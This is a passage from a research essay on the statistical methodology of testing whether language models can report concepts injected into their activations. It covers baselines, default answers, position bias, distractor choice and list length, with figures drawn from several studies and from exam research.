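The second shows how often they correctly answered "none" in clean runs:

| Model | Digits | Letters | Words | Digits, shuffled | Letters, shuffled | Words, shuffled |
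|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 13.3% | 76.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.3% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 50.0% |

With every set of labels, every model scored above the 10% expected from guessing among the positions. This is good evidence that the models used the injection and did not depend on a fixed match between a label and its place. But shuffling lowered accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 4 points for Qwen with digits and up to 43 points for Gemma with words. No kind of label was best for all the models. Qwen did worst with digits, while Llama and Gemma did best with them when the digits were in order.

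The clean-run percentages come from only 30 prompts each, so the drop from 93.3% to 90.0% for Gemma with digits is a single prompt. The drop for Llama with digits is far too large to attribute to the small sample. Llama correctly answered "none" on 21 of the 30 prompts with ordered digits and on only four with shuffled digits, although only the order of the labels had changed. With shuffled digits, it named a position in most clean runs, so naming one was poor evidence of an injection. Its choice of position was still informative, because its accuracy was 35.7% and the chance rate with a none option can't exceed 10% here.

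Some of the lost accuracy arises when the model converts a position into a label. In another experiment, Zou and colleagues made a few attention heads attend to a chosen position and recorded which label the model gave. Gemma gave the label for a position that was neither the chosen one nor the injected one in 0.9% of runs when the number words were in order, and in 21.9% when they were shuffled, although it had the same information about position in both cases.

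A concept list requires a similar step from entry to label, so shuffled labels could lower accuracy there too. The size of the effect may differ, because the label in the location task is right beside the altered word. With a concept list, the injection usually happens earlier in the conversation, and the model has to find the matching entry by its meaning before it can give the label.

### How the researchers chose the words and concepts

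The accuracies in the first table apply to concepts that Zou and colleagues selected because the models could locate them. For each model, they first used 1,000 common words to find the layer and strength with the highest accuracy. They then tried every other eligible word in the model's vocabulary on three lists, kept the best 3,000, tested those on 30 lists and kept the best 300. A random third of these became the test concepts. The test lists contained new words, so the results generalize to injections in new places, but they are weak evidence of how well a model would locate an ordinary concept.

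One can measure the effect of this selection by comparing the selected concepts with 100 that the researchers drew from the lowest-ranked 300 of the 3,000, though even these had passed the first round of selection. With ordered digits, accuracy on these 100 was 1.7% for Qwen, 21.0% for Llama and 18.3% for Gemma.

The way the concepts were selected may also exaggerate the effect of shuffling. The selection prompt numbered the words from 0 to 9 in order, so it favoured concepts that worked well with ordered digits. Some may have been selected because of luck or a quirk of that format, and their accuracy would then fall under any other labelling. This can't be the whole explanation, since shuffling also reduced accuracy with letters and number words, which weren't used in the selection.

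The researchers also screened the listed words. Without any injection, they began the model's answer with "It is located in TOKEN" and measured how likely it was to choose each word at each position. They removed words the model strongly favored or avoided and grouped the rest into lists with similar average preferences. This is a sensible way to reduce default answers, and experimenters could screen a concept list the same way. However, the screened lists show less bias than an unscreened list would. The screening also did not allow a "none" answer, so it could not prevent Llama from naming positions in clean runs.

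For Llama and Gemma, injection worked best at the output of the first layer, with vectors six and five times as long as the activations they altered. The researchers took the vectors from the same layer, where the model has done little processing, so the vectors may carry less of a concept's meaning than those from deeper layers. To check whether an out-of-place word alone would lead the models to choose its position, they replaced one listed word with the concept word or a random word and injected nothing. The models named the replaced word's position in only 0.9% to 11.1% of runs. This check is milder than adding typing errors to one of several ordinary sentences, because a different word doesn't stand out much in a list of unrelated words.

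### Separate parts of the model for "whether" and "where"

Zou and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the models produced their answers. They copied the outputs of selected attention heads between injected and clean runs at the last token before the answer.

In the middle layers, they found groups of 32 heads, 3% to 4% of all the heads in each model, that influence whether the model names any position. They call these gate heads. The table shows how the answers changed, averaged over the six sets of labels:

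| Model | Names a position in clean runs | After copying gate heads from an injected run | "None" in injected runs | After copying gate heads from a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 41.8% | 37.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2% | 69.3% | 25.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 62.6% | 23.8% | 80.7% |

An optimization procedure selected the heads for these effects, so some effect is unsurprising. Random groups of 32 heads from the same layers had a weaker effect. The procedure used only ordered digits as labels, but the selected heads also had the expected effect under all the other labels.

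One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, help select the position. They attend to the token just after the injected word. To separate the two roles, the researchers took a clean run and copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of runs and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. The roles are not fully separate, however. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention in Gemma, the model named the new position in 36.0% of runs and the original one in 27.6%.

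*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar arrangement for naming concepts. Some features promote a default "No", and an injection can suppress them through features in earlier layers. Identifying the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The paper used a different method and task, so the resemblance supports the general idea of two stages but not the role of any particular heads.

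In the location task, a model with clean gate heads still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of runs when its router heads had outputs from an injected run. If a concept list works the same way, a "none" answer is not evidence that the model lacks information about the concept. Overall accuracy therefore depends on both how often the model names a position and how often the named position is correct. Dividing average accuracy by the average naming rate gives the accuracy of the named positions, which was about 87% for Qwen and Gemma and about 59% for Llama. "None" accounts for roughly 83% of Qwen's errors but only 45% of Llama's, so removing that option might help Qwen a great deal but leave many of Llama's mistakes.

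### Random directions and the right chance rate

A model might name the right position because it notices any large disturbance, whatever its direction. To test this, Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with 600 random vectors of the same length and used ordered digits. The first three columns of figures are from their paper, and the last is arithmetic from the first two:

| Model | Correct position | Any position, injected runs | Any position, clean runs | Correct ÷ any position |
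|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.84% | 3.37% | 3.33% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.71% | 24.90% | 30.00% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.00% | 4.59% | 6.67% | 0% |

The researchers describe accuracy as below chance and conclude that the models respond to what was injected, not merely to the fact that something was. Their chance rate of 10% does not account for the none option. The right baseline is one tenth of the rate at which each model named a position, or 0.34% for Qwen and 2.5% for Llama. Both models were more than twice as accurate as that, because they were right about a quarter of the time when they named a position, rather than one time in ten.

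So Qwen's and Llama's answers contained some information about where the random vectors were. This does not show that the models detected the vectors, because both models named a position at most negligibly more often than in clean runs. Random vectors may rarely affect the gate heads but still influence which position the model names when it would have named one anyway. Zou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

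The evidence also rests on very few lists. Qwen named a position on one of the 30 clean prompts and Llama on nine, and most of the answers with random vectors may come from those same prompts. Selection could also raise the figure. If a model tends to name the fourth word and noise elsewhere in the list makes it switch to "none", the remaining answers will be correct more than a tenth of the time without the model locating the injection.

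Gemma's result suggests that noise can have the opposite effect. The model named a position in about 8,300 of 180,000 runs. If those answers were unrelated to the injection, about 830 should have been correct, but almost none were. One explanation is that Gemma tended to choose a particular word on two of the lists and stopped choosing it when the noise fell on that word. The near-zero accuracy would then be evidence that the injection affected the answer.

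The low naming rates still support the researchers' main point that a large disturbance is not enough to make these models report an injection. But comparing random vectors with the selected concepts overstates the contrast, because only the concepts were selected for success. The low-ranked concepts are a fairer comparison. Llama located them much more often than random vectors (21.0% against 6.7%), as did Gemma (18.3% against zero), but Qwen's rates differed little (1.7% against 0.8%).

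## Runs with no concept to find, and the answers models give by default

Random vectors are one way to find out how a model answers when there is no concept to identify. A correct answer is evidence that the model identified the concept only to the extent that the model would have been less likely to give that answer without the concept. The estimate of that likelihood depends on the baseline. The table compares six baselines for a test in which "love" is the injected concept.

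| Baseline | What the researcher does | What the comparison removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | Shows the same list and injects nothing | Preferences the model already has for positions, labels and concepts | Preferences that appear only under injection |
| Random noise | Injects a random vector of the same length | Effects of any disturbance of that size | Effects shared by concept vectors but not by noise |
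| Unlisted concept | Injects "volcano", which is not an option | Effects that concept vectors have in common | Resemblances between "volcano" and an option |
| Other listed concepts | Injects "bread", "fear" and so on, and counts the answers "love" | The same common effects, without extra runs | Specific confusions between listed concepts |
| Question withheld | Shows the options without the question | Cues in the options themselves | Biases that the question creates |
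| Concept in the text | Writes about love in the prompt and injects nothing | Nothing, since it measures the best score the format allows | All the biases |

### Noise and unlisted concepts

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used noise as a control, but only for the yes-or-no question. Over 16 prompts, their concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.24 points. With one prompt, noise alone added 10.9 points. The researchers did not report which answers the model chose from the list under noise, so we can't tell from this control whether noise would also have moved the model towards "programming".

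A run with injected noise is little more informative than a clean run if the noise has no effect. In the location task, for example, Zou and colleagues measured similar naming rates in runs with random vectors and in clean runs. But noise sometimes does have an effect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model, which sentence had changed. At the best setting, the model was right in 89.6% of trials. Half of these trials used random vectors, so its accuracy on those must have been at least 79%, even if it never missed a concept vector. Rubin and colleagues altered every word of the sentence and offered no "none" option, which may explain why noise had a much larger effect than in the location task.

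Injecting a concept that is not among the answer options matches the injections under test more closely, because its vector comes from the same procedure, but no option is correct. If the model picks "programming" whether the injected concept is volcanoes, teapots or glaciers, then "programming" is its default answer under injection. Showing this requires several unlisted concepts, because any one of them may happen to resemble an option.

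### Why a clean run is not enough

A clean run shows which answer the model prefers when nothing has disturbed it. The injection can change that preference without telling the model anything about the concept. In this invented example, the researcher offers four concepts and records how often the model chooses each:

| Run | "Love" | "Bread" | "Music" | "Fear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
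| Love injected | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Bread injected | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Music injected | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fear injected | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Any injection switches the model's default answer from "music" to "love", so comparisons with the clean run are misleading. They make the "love" vector look very effective, because the share of "love" rises from 10% to 70%, and they make the "music" vector appear to drive the model away from "music". The "bread" vector produces exactly the same answers as the "love" vector. Only "fear" is chosen clearly more often under its own vector (30%) than under each of the others (10%).

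The background rate reveals this because it comes from runs that also contain an injection. As defined earlier, however, it includes the runs with the concept itself. With m concepts, the average over the other concepts alone is

background from others = [m × B(c) − P(c | c)] / (m − 1)

For "love", B is 65%, and the formula gives 63.3%. The "love" vector therefore adds 6.7 points, not 60.

Even those 6.7 points arise because the "fear" vector draws some answers away from "love" and so lowers its background, not because the model recognised love. A model that recognised bread, music and fear every time would have a background of zero for "love", even if it answered "love" whenever it recognised nothing. Measuring the background with unlisted concepts avoids this problem, because no correct option competes with the default answer. The background over the other listed concepts is still a closer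 comparison than a clean run, and it requires no extra runs.

Questions with an obvious answer show that runs without an injection can understate how often a model wrongly answers yes when a concept is injected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The model always answered no without an injection, but with concepts injected at layer 30 and a strength of 6, it answered yes in 16.3% of its coherent replies. In a similar test, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time. At these settings, it reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these false answers, but the appropriate baseline for those reports is still well above the zero suggested by runs without an injection.

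Clean runs remain useful for checking the measurement itself, because a score above chance with nothing to find usually means that something other than the injection reveals the target. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations of networks with random, untrained weights. Just after the list, the probe was right 31.5% of the time with an injection and 11.5% without one, close to the chance rate of 11.1%. In a pretrained model, the score without an injection was too high, and they could not explain why, so they drew no conclusions from that model about how training changes the signal.

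### "Apple" and other default answers

Free naming provides the best evidence on default answers because the model can name anything. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts, Lindsey's original 50 and 771 other common nouns, into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In 4,733 replies, Qwen claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong concept. It named "apple" in 74.8% of these replies and "dog", the second most common wrong name, in 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong name, at 21.3%.

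Using published ratings of English words, Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen's wrong names were more concrete and more positive than the concepts they had injected. With "apple" left out, average concreteness was 4.06 for the wrong names and 3.70 for the injected concepts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The corresponding averages for positivity were 6.59 and 5.79, on a scale from 1 to 9. Llama's wrong names were also more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts.

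They conclude that the models detect something unusual without reliable access to what it is, and then fall back on a typical noun. The large number of "apple" answers supports this. They also point out that the wrong names had no connection with the injected concepts, but this is weaker evidence. They had told the model that graded the replies to accept anything in the same area of meaning, such as "weather" for lightning. Near misses therefore counted as correct, so the names counted as wrong were almost bound to be unrelated.

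To find out where "apple" came from, they measured its probability as the first word of a reply to simple requests, without any injection:

| Request | "Apple" in Qwen | "Apple" in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Name a word. | 96.9% | 0.01% |
| Say a word, any word. | 68.0% | under 0.01% |
| Name a noun, any noun. | 35.2% | under 0.01% |
| Say a word. | 21.3% | 0.01% |
| Pick a random word. | 2.4% | under 0.01% |
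| What word are you thinking of? | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

"Apple" is evidently a typical word for Qwen, but small changes in the wording of the request can change its answer a lot. Llama tended to answer such requests with "Cloud" or "Mountain", so these probes would not have predicted its "apple" answers.

A clean run, with the injection prompt but no injection, would not have predicted these answers either. The probability of "apple" in Qwen never exceeded 0.014% at any layer. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the prompt does not simply act as a request to name a word. This inference holds only if the model might have named a word at the point where the probability was measured. A reply to "Do you detect an injected thought?" normally opens with a yes, a no or a phrase such as "I do not", so "apple" would be improbable as the first word with or without a default. A better clean run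 would use the prepared opening from forced identification, which ends in "The thought is about", and record what followed. If the model then wrote "apple", that answer would be its default even without an injection, and the injection would only have led it to claim a detection.

The injection also seems to contribute to the default. Without an injection, Qwen denied having a special interest in fruits. When Lederman and Mahowald injected ten concepts unrelated to fruit, such as "editor" and "situation", Qwen said yes 22.7% of the time. The default also depends on the settings, since "apple" made up more than 85% of the wrong concepts Qwen named at layers 20 to 35 with strengths of 5 and 6. A researcher therefore has to measure default answers at the same layer and strength as the test.

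The default answers models give when naming a concept freely don't reliably predict the ones they give when choosing from a list. In the list experiment, the smaller Qwen model overwhelmingly answered "programming" or "truth", whichever of the nine concepts the researchers had injected. It rarely chose typical, concrete, pleasant nouns such as "cats" and "bread", which the free-naming results would suggest as defaults. Differences in model, prompt and answer format may all have contributed.

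### Exam options without the question

The exam equivalent of a run with no concept to find is to show the model the options without the question. In August 2026, Ovcharov ran this test on 11,990 four-option questions from the examination for Ukrainian appeal court judges. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". The civil code uses "minor", so a model that has learned the code's wording can reject the other option without seeing the question.

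Without seeing the question, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, picked the correct option 38.3% of the time over eight random orders, compared with a chance rate of 25%. It got 1,419 questions right in all eight orders, while chance would predict about 0.2. Ovcharov then dropped the questions Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%, so a list screened against one model's preferences can still match another's.

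A model can score above 25% without using the options' content. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A on 92% of the questions, and A was correct more often than any other letter. To estimate the score a model would get from its position preferences alone, Ovcharov multiplied the share of its answers at each position by the share of correct answers there and added the products. This is the chance-rate formula with positions instead of concepts. Llama's preference for A would give it 28.7%, only half a point below its actual score.

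### Accuracies that should sum to one

A further test needs no such correction. Ovcharov took 400 of the remaining questions and moved the correct option to each of the four places in turn, keeping the others in the same relative order. Let q(j) be the share of answers in which the model picks place j. If the model ignores what the options say, it is right exactly when its preferred place happens to hold the correct option, so

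accuracy with the correct option at place j = q(j)

The model always picks one of the four places, so the q(j) sum to 1, and so must the four accuracies. Their mean is therefore 25%, however strongly the model prefers some places over others. A sum above 1 means that the correct option's content makes the model more likely to pick it, and a sum below 1 would mean that the content makes this less likely.

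| Model | Gap between best and worst place | Sum of accuracies | Mean accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% | 23.9% to 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% | 32.5% to 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% | 46.1% to 54.2% |

Amazon's Nova Pro served as a control because it had scored near chance without the question. Its sum is slightly above 1, but the interval for its mean includes 25%, so the difference may be noise. Sonnet strongly prefers the last place but also responds to content. It picked the last place 45.0% of the time overall and was right 65.0% of the time when the correct option was there. For the first place, the two figures were 7.7% and 12.2%. GPT-5.6 has almost no preference for any place and responds to content more than the other models.

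Shuffling the options cannot remove this response, because the cue is in the words. "Minor everyday transactions" is as recognisable in position D as in position A. Averaging over more orders cancels position preference more precisely, but the mean for Sonnet still settles at 35.7% instead of 25%. The cue disappears only when the options carry no content of their own. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-choice options are references such as "i and iii", which point to statements in the hidden question. Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% on them without the question.

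### The same test on a concept list

In a concept test, the injection takes the place of the exam question because it makes one option correct. The equivalent test is a clean run in which the researcher names a target, such as "love", but does not inject it. The researcher moves "love" through every position on the list, records how often the model picks it at each, and adds up the rates. The sum is 1 if the model ignores the concept words and higher if "love" is a default answer.

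Cyclic orders give these sums for all the concepts at once. Each run produces one answer, so the sums must average 1. Default answers therefore leave overall accuracy at chance when every concept is the target equally often.

This no longer holds if some of the listed concepts are never targets. Suppose a list contains "love", "fear", "bread" and "volcano", but the researcher only ever injects love or fear. A model biased toward emotion words might have sums of 1.6 each for "love" and "fear" and 0.4 each for the other two. Its accuracy without any injection would be 40%, not 25%, and shuffling the list would not reduce it.

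The sum of 1.6 for "love" corresponds to a rate of 40%. If the model chose "love" in 60% of runs with the "love" vector, the sum would be 2.4. If the sum were 2.2 with other concepts injected, most of the gain over the clean run would come from injection in general. The test separates content from position, but separating the injected concept from a default answer also requires a baseline from runs with other concepts injected. With a none option, the benchmark for the sum is the naming rate instead of 1.

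A researcher can also inject a concept without asking about it, for instance by telling the model to pick any number from the list. If the "love" vector makes the model pick the number for "love" just as often as when it is asked about an injected thought, the injection affects the choice, but the answer is not specifically a report about an injected thought.

### The best score the format allows

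The other baselines estimate how well a model would do without the injected information, while writing the concept in the text estimates how well it would do if that information were plainly available. Stating that the concept is "love" and asking for its number tests only whether the model can find the right label. Putting a passage about love in the opening message and giving the list later is closer to an injection, because the model has to work out the topic from earlier text and match it to an entry.

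The question has to make sense whether the concept is in the activations or in the text. If the researcher asks which concept they injected but has only supplied a passage about love, the correct answer is "none". When Lederman and Mahowald placed a concept word in the conversation without injecting anything, neither model reported an injected thought. The three-way prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* can avoid this problem because it covers interventions on both the text and the activations, and the model must also name the concept in either case.

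With this upper limit, a researcher can express the result as a share of the possible gain:

share = (accuracy with injection − background) / (accuracy with text − background)

Suppose a model picks "fear" in 30% of runs with the "fear" vector, 10% of runs with other vectors and 50% of runs with a passage about fear. Compared with the 10% baseline, the injection adds 20 percentage points, half of the 40 that the passage adds. If the passage also yielded only 30%, the injection would match the text, and the low accuracy would suggest a problem with the list or the labels.

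## Choosing the wrong answers on the list

A correct answer shows only that the model could tell the injected concept from the others on the list. A rough idea of the concept is enough when the others have little in common with it, but the model needs more specific information when they are similar to it.

### Two lists for "love"

Suppose a researcher injects "love" and offers one of these lists:

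| Distractors | Options | What the model needs in order to choose "love" |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | love, bread, granite, trumpet, algebra | Anything that fits love better than the rest, such as "a feeling" |
| Related | love, friendship, desire, admiration, gratitude | Something that separates love from other warm feelings |

Success on the first list would show only that some information about the topic influenced the answer, because a "joy" vector might well produce the same answer. Success on the second list would be much better evidence that the model represents love in particular.

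Failure on the second list is harder to interpret. The vector the researcher calls "love" may be vague, so "desire" could be a fair reading of it. Near-synonyms such as "affection" are therefore poor distractors, because the researcher can't be sure they are wrong. It helps to inject the vector while the model writes freely and count how often each listed word appears.

If the injection ends before the list appears, the researcher can test both lists from the same altered model state, because later text does not change the stored keys and values. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the lists.

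Researchers should also use each concept on the related list as the target in some trials. If they build the list around "love" and inject only that concept, the target is always the option that all the others resemble. A model might pick it for that reason even without an injection, just as some models picked correct exam answers without seeing the questions.

### What a model can score from the category alone

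Many lists mix related and unrelated concepts. Suppose a model always recognises the category of the injected concept and guesses within it. If a category contains n of the m listed concepts, it supplies the target in n/m of the trials, and the model guesses correctly in 1/n of those. Each category therefore adds 1/m to the accuracy, whatever its size. With g categories,

category-only accuracy = Σ (n/m) × (1/n) = g/m

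The result still holds if the model favours one concept in each category, provided that every concept is the target equally often. On the related list above, all five options belong to one category, so the baseline is the ordinary chance rate of 20%. On the unrelated list, each option belongs to a different category, so the baseline is 100% because knowing the category is enough to identify the target.

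The mutual information of such a model equals the uncertainty about the category:

category-only information = Σ (n/m) log₂(m/n)

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues chose their nine concepts to span emotions and related themes (love, fear, death), abstract notions (truth, creativity, programming, music) and concrete objects (cats, bread). A model that identified only the category and guessed within it would score 33.3% and 1.53 bits. Under the prompt with detailed figures, the model scored lower on both measures, at 29.7% and 1.05 bits. Even the best result from the 24 prompts, 1.66 bits, is only 0.13 bits above the baseline. Taken alone, the summary figures are weak evidence that the model distinguished concepts within a category.

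The model did not behave like a category-only guesser, however. According to the background rates in the detailed results, it chose one of the four abstract notions in 82.5% of runs and one of the two objects in 0.4%. A category-only guesser would have chosen an abstract notion in 44.4% of runs and an object in 22.2%. Many of the model's wrong answers were also from a different group than the correct answer. It tended to mistake love for truth, and cats and bread for programming or truth. Other wrong answers were from the same group. The model often mistook fear for death, and the totals imply that a large share of its wrong answers for creativity and music were other abstract notions. The category-only baseline limits what the summary figures can show, but it does not explain how the model produced them.

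The figures for individual concepts show that the model clearly separated "love" from the other two members of its group, "fear" and "death", at least with this prompt and the "love" vector. It chose "love" in 38.9% of runs with that vector, and its background rate for "love" implies that it did so in at most 4.6% of runs with either the "fear" or the "death" vector.

A researcher with the whole confusion matrix can split the mutual information into two parts:

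I(concept; answer) = I(category; answer) + I(concept; answer | category)

The last term is the information about the concept that remains once the category is known. It is zero for a category-only model and at most 1.64 bits for this list. The researcher should choose the categories before seeing the answers, because some of the many ways to group nine concepts will fit the confusions by chance.

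### Matching the options

A model may pick one wrong answer far more often than another that is equally wrong. A very attractive wrong answer can make the model miss questions it would otherwise get right, and one that the model never picks makes the test no harder. Matching the options on properties that influence the model's choices reduces both problems.

The default-answer rate is the most useful property because it reflects biases even when the researcher doesn't know their cause. The researcher can measure it in clean runs and in runs with unlisted concepts, then remove the options that the model strongly favours or avoids, much as Zou and colleagues screened their words. For Qwen3-235B, "apple" would be an obvious option to remove.

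Word frequency and concreteness are also worth matching, since models' wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete nouns when they name the concept freely. If a list mixes concrete words like "bread" with abstract ones like "truth", a model that merely preferred abstract words would do well on the abstract half. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* uses published data that suit this purpose, including concreteness ratings for about 40,000 English words, ratings of emotional tone for about 14,000, and a large set of word counts. The ratings come from people, so they are only substitutes for the model's own preferences.

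Token length matters most when the model answers with the concept word itself. A two-token word's probability is the probability of its first token times the probability of its second token given the first, so words with more tokens tend to get lower scores. Comparing only first tokens removes this penalty but can't distinguish words that start with the same token. If the model answers with a digit that labels the word, the word's length has no direct effect on the score, though it might still affect how the model reads the entry.

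Similarity in meaning to a human reader need not match similarity inside the model. The usual measure for two concept vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The more similar the distractors are to the target, the harder the list is.

Concept vectors also differ in how readily the model detects them, which similarity alone doesn't capture. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a simple classifier used the vectors of 500 concepts to predict which ones Gemma3-27B would detect relatively often. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the more often and less often detected concepts, was 75.6%. The direction along which the vectors varied most, which accounted for 18.4% of the variance, was almost the same as the difference between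 the two groups' average vectors. Concepts further along this difference direction tended to be easier for the model to put into words, with a rank correlation of 0.605. If the options on a test differ in their position along this direction, a high score for one concept may mean only that its vector is easy to detect. A researcher could match the options on that position and then compare the rest of each vector for similarity.

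### Wrong answers that the model never chooses

Exam designers have long checked whether examinees choose the wrong answers, called distractors. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, counted a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 5% of examinees chose it, or if stronger examinees chose it more often than weaker ones. The second condition has a rough equivalent in concept tests. If the model chooses "desire" more often as the researcher strengthens the "love" injection, the vector may also encode desire.

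Functioning distractors are scarce even in professional exams. Haladyna and Downing studied three testing programmes in *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* (1993) and found that questions seldom had more than three useful options, including the correct one. One of their exams had 200 questions for American physicians. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* (Kilgour and Tayyaba, 2015) reports that none of those questions had four functioning distractors and only 8.4% had three. Kilgour and Tayyaba also examined 480 five-option questions from a British medical school. Of the 1,920 distractors, 55.3% were non-functioning, and students never chose 17.8%.

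The 5% rule gives a similar result for the nine-concept list. When a different concept was injected, the model chose programming in about 36% of runs, truth in 24%, death in 11% and music in 6%. It chose each of the other five in less than 1%, so the list had only four functioning distractors. The overall distribution of answers limits the mutual information to 2.06 bits, compared with 3.17 bits for a model that uses all nine options equally.

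In a balanced test with m options, chance accuracy stays at 1/m even if the model never picks some of them. It rises if those options are also never the correct answer. For example, if the researcher injects only seven of nine listed concepts and the model never picks the other two, chance accuracy is one in seven rather than one in nine.

The remedy is to try the list on separate trials and replace the options that the model never picks, but there may not be enough good replacements. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) had language models write wrong answers and found that their suggestions overlapped most on a set of science questions. The paper takes this as a sign that those questions have few reasonable wrong answers. Similarly, there may be few concepts close enough to "bread" to use as options.

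### How many options to offer

Exam research suggests that short lists of answers are often enough. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of studies, Michael Rodriguez recommended one correct option and two plausible distractors, as quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018). He found that adding more options did little to improve question or test-score statistics. When Kilgour and Tayyaba simulated removing the two least-chosen distractors from each question, the average mark rose from 68% to 71%, while reliability stayed at 0.81. They assumed that students who had chosen a removed option would guess at random. A Swiss study they cite instead marked such students correct and found that reliability dropped markedly.

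The best number for a concept test depends on how the model arrives at its answers. In one simple account, it either knows the target or guesses evenly. In another, described earlier with d′, every option produces noisy evidence and the model picks the highest value. The table starts from a model that is right 58.4% of the time with two options, which corresponds to knowing the target in 16.8% of trials or to a d′ of 0.3. It gives the approximate number of independent trials needed for expected accuracy to be two standard errors above chance:

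| Options | Model knows or guesses | Every option gives noisy evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 70 | 115 |
| 5 | 35 | 110 |
| 9 | 18 | 120 |

Under the first account, each extra option makes lucky guesses rarer and so reduces the number of trials needed. Under the second, it also adds another chance for a distractor to beat the target by luck. The best list length under the second account is around five options, though lengths from three to nine differ little, and a list of 100 would need about 360 trials. These calculations ignore answer biases and the correlation between trials with the same concept, both of which increase the number of trials needed.

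Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among 4 to 100 sentences. They used the same 30 faulty sentences throughout and, for each one, drew the distractors (the correct sentences) 1,000 times, either from a pool of simple sentences or from one that also contained longer and more complex ones. With 100 options, the Korean model EXAONE-4.0-32B found the error 71.4% of the time among simple sentences and 14.0% of the time among the mixed ones. Since the faulty sentences were the same, the difference came from the distractors. The mixed distractors were harder because of their length and grammar rather than their similarity to the faulty sentence, so the experiment is only partly comparable to a test that lists related concepts.

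The table below shows the results for the mixed pool. The third column of figures is calculated from the first, assuming that d′ stays constant as the list grows. The last column shows how much more often the model chose one of the first ten sentences than the error was among them.

| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Expected at 100 with constant d′ | Excess choices of first ten |
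|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 85.7% | 87% | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 76% | 2.5 points |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 46% | 1.5 points |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 56% | 52.6 points |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31% | 31.2 points |

Lee and Son corrected the scores for guessing and took the remaining decline as a sign that short lists overstate what models can do. That correction assumes the model either knows the answer or guesses. If the evidence is noisy, much of the decline would occur without any loss of ability. The results for the two Gemini models are close to that prediction, but the last two models, which concentrated their answers in the first ten places, scored far below it. The long list seems to have created a strong order effect for them.

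Prompt length does not explain most of the decline. When Lee and Son added irrelevant text to prompts with 100 options, the accuracy of the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0 varied by less than 14 percentage points across the types of padding. HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy varied by 47 points in the simple pool.

Training can also make a model more accurate on lists of a particular length. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on questions with two to ten options. Accuracy was highest when the test questions had the same number of options as the training questions, and fell as the difference grew. A model's result on a list of nine concepts may partly reflect its training on nine-option questions.

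When signals are weak, a list of about five well-matched concepts is a reasonable starting point. Five concepts may be too few for the whole experiment, so the researcher can draw many different lists of five from a larger pool, using all the concepts equally often as targets and equally often as distractors.

### When the correct concept is missing

With every list so far, the model can succeed by comparing the options and choosing the one that fits best, even if it fits badly. An option such as "a concept not on this list" requires the model to judge whether any listed concept fits well enough. This differs from "no injection", which would be wrong whenever the researcher injects an unlisted concept.

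Even in ordinary exams, language models do worse when the correct answer is "None of the above". Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU questions. When they replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", accuracy fell by roughly 30% to 50%, even though the models could reason step by step. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When they replaced a wrong answer instead, accuracy stayed close to normal. In one study of people that Tam and colleagues cite, average scores also fell, from 61.4% to 41.8%, when "None of the above" was correct.

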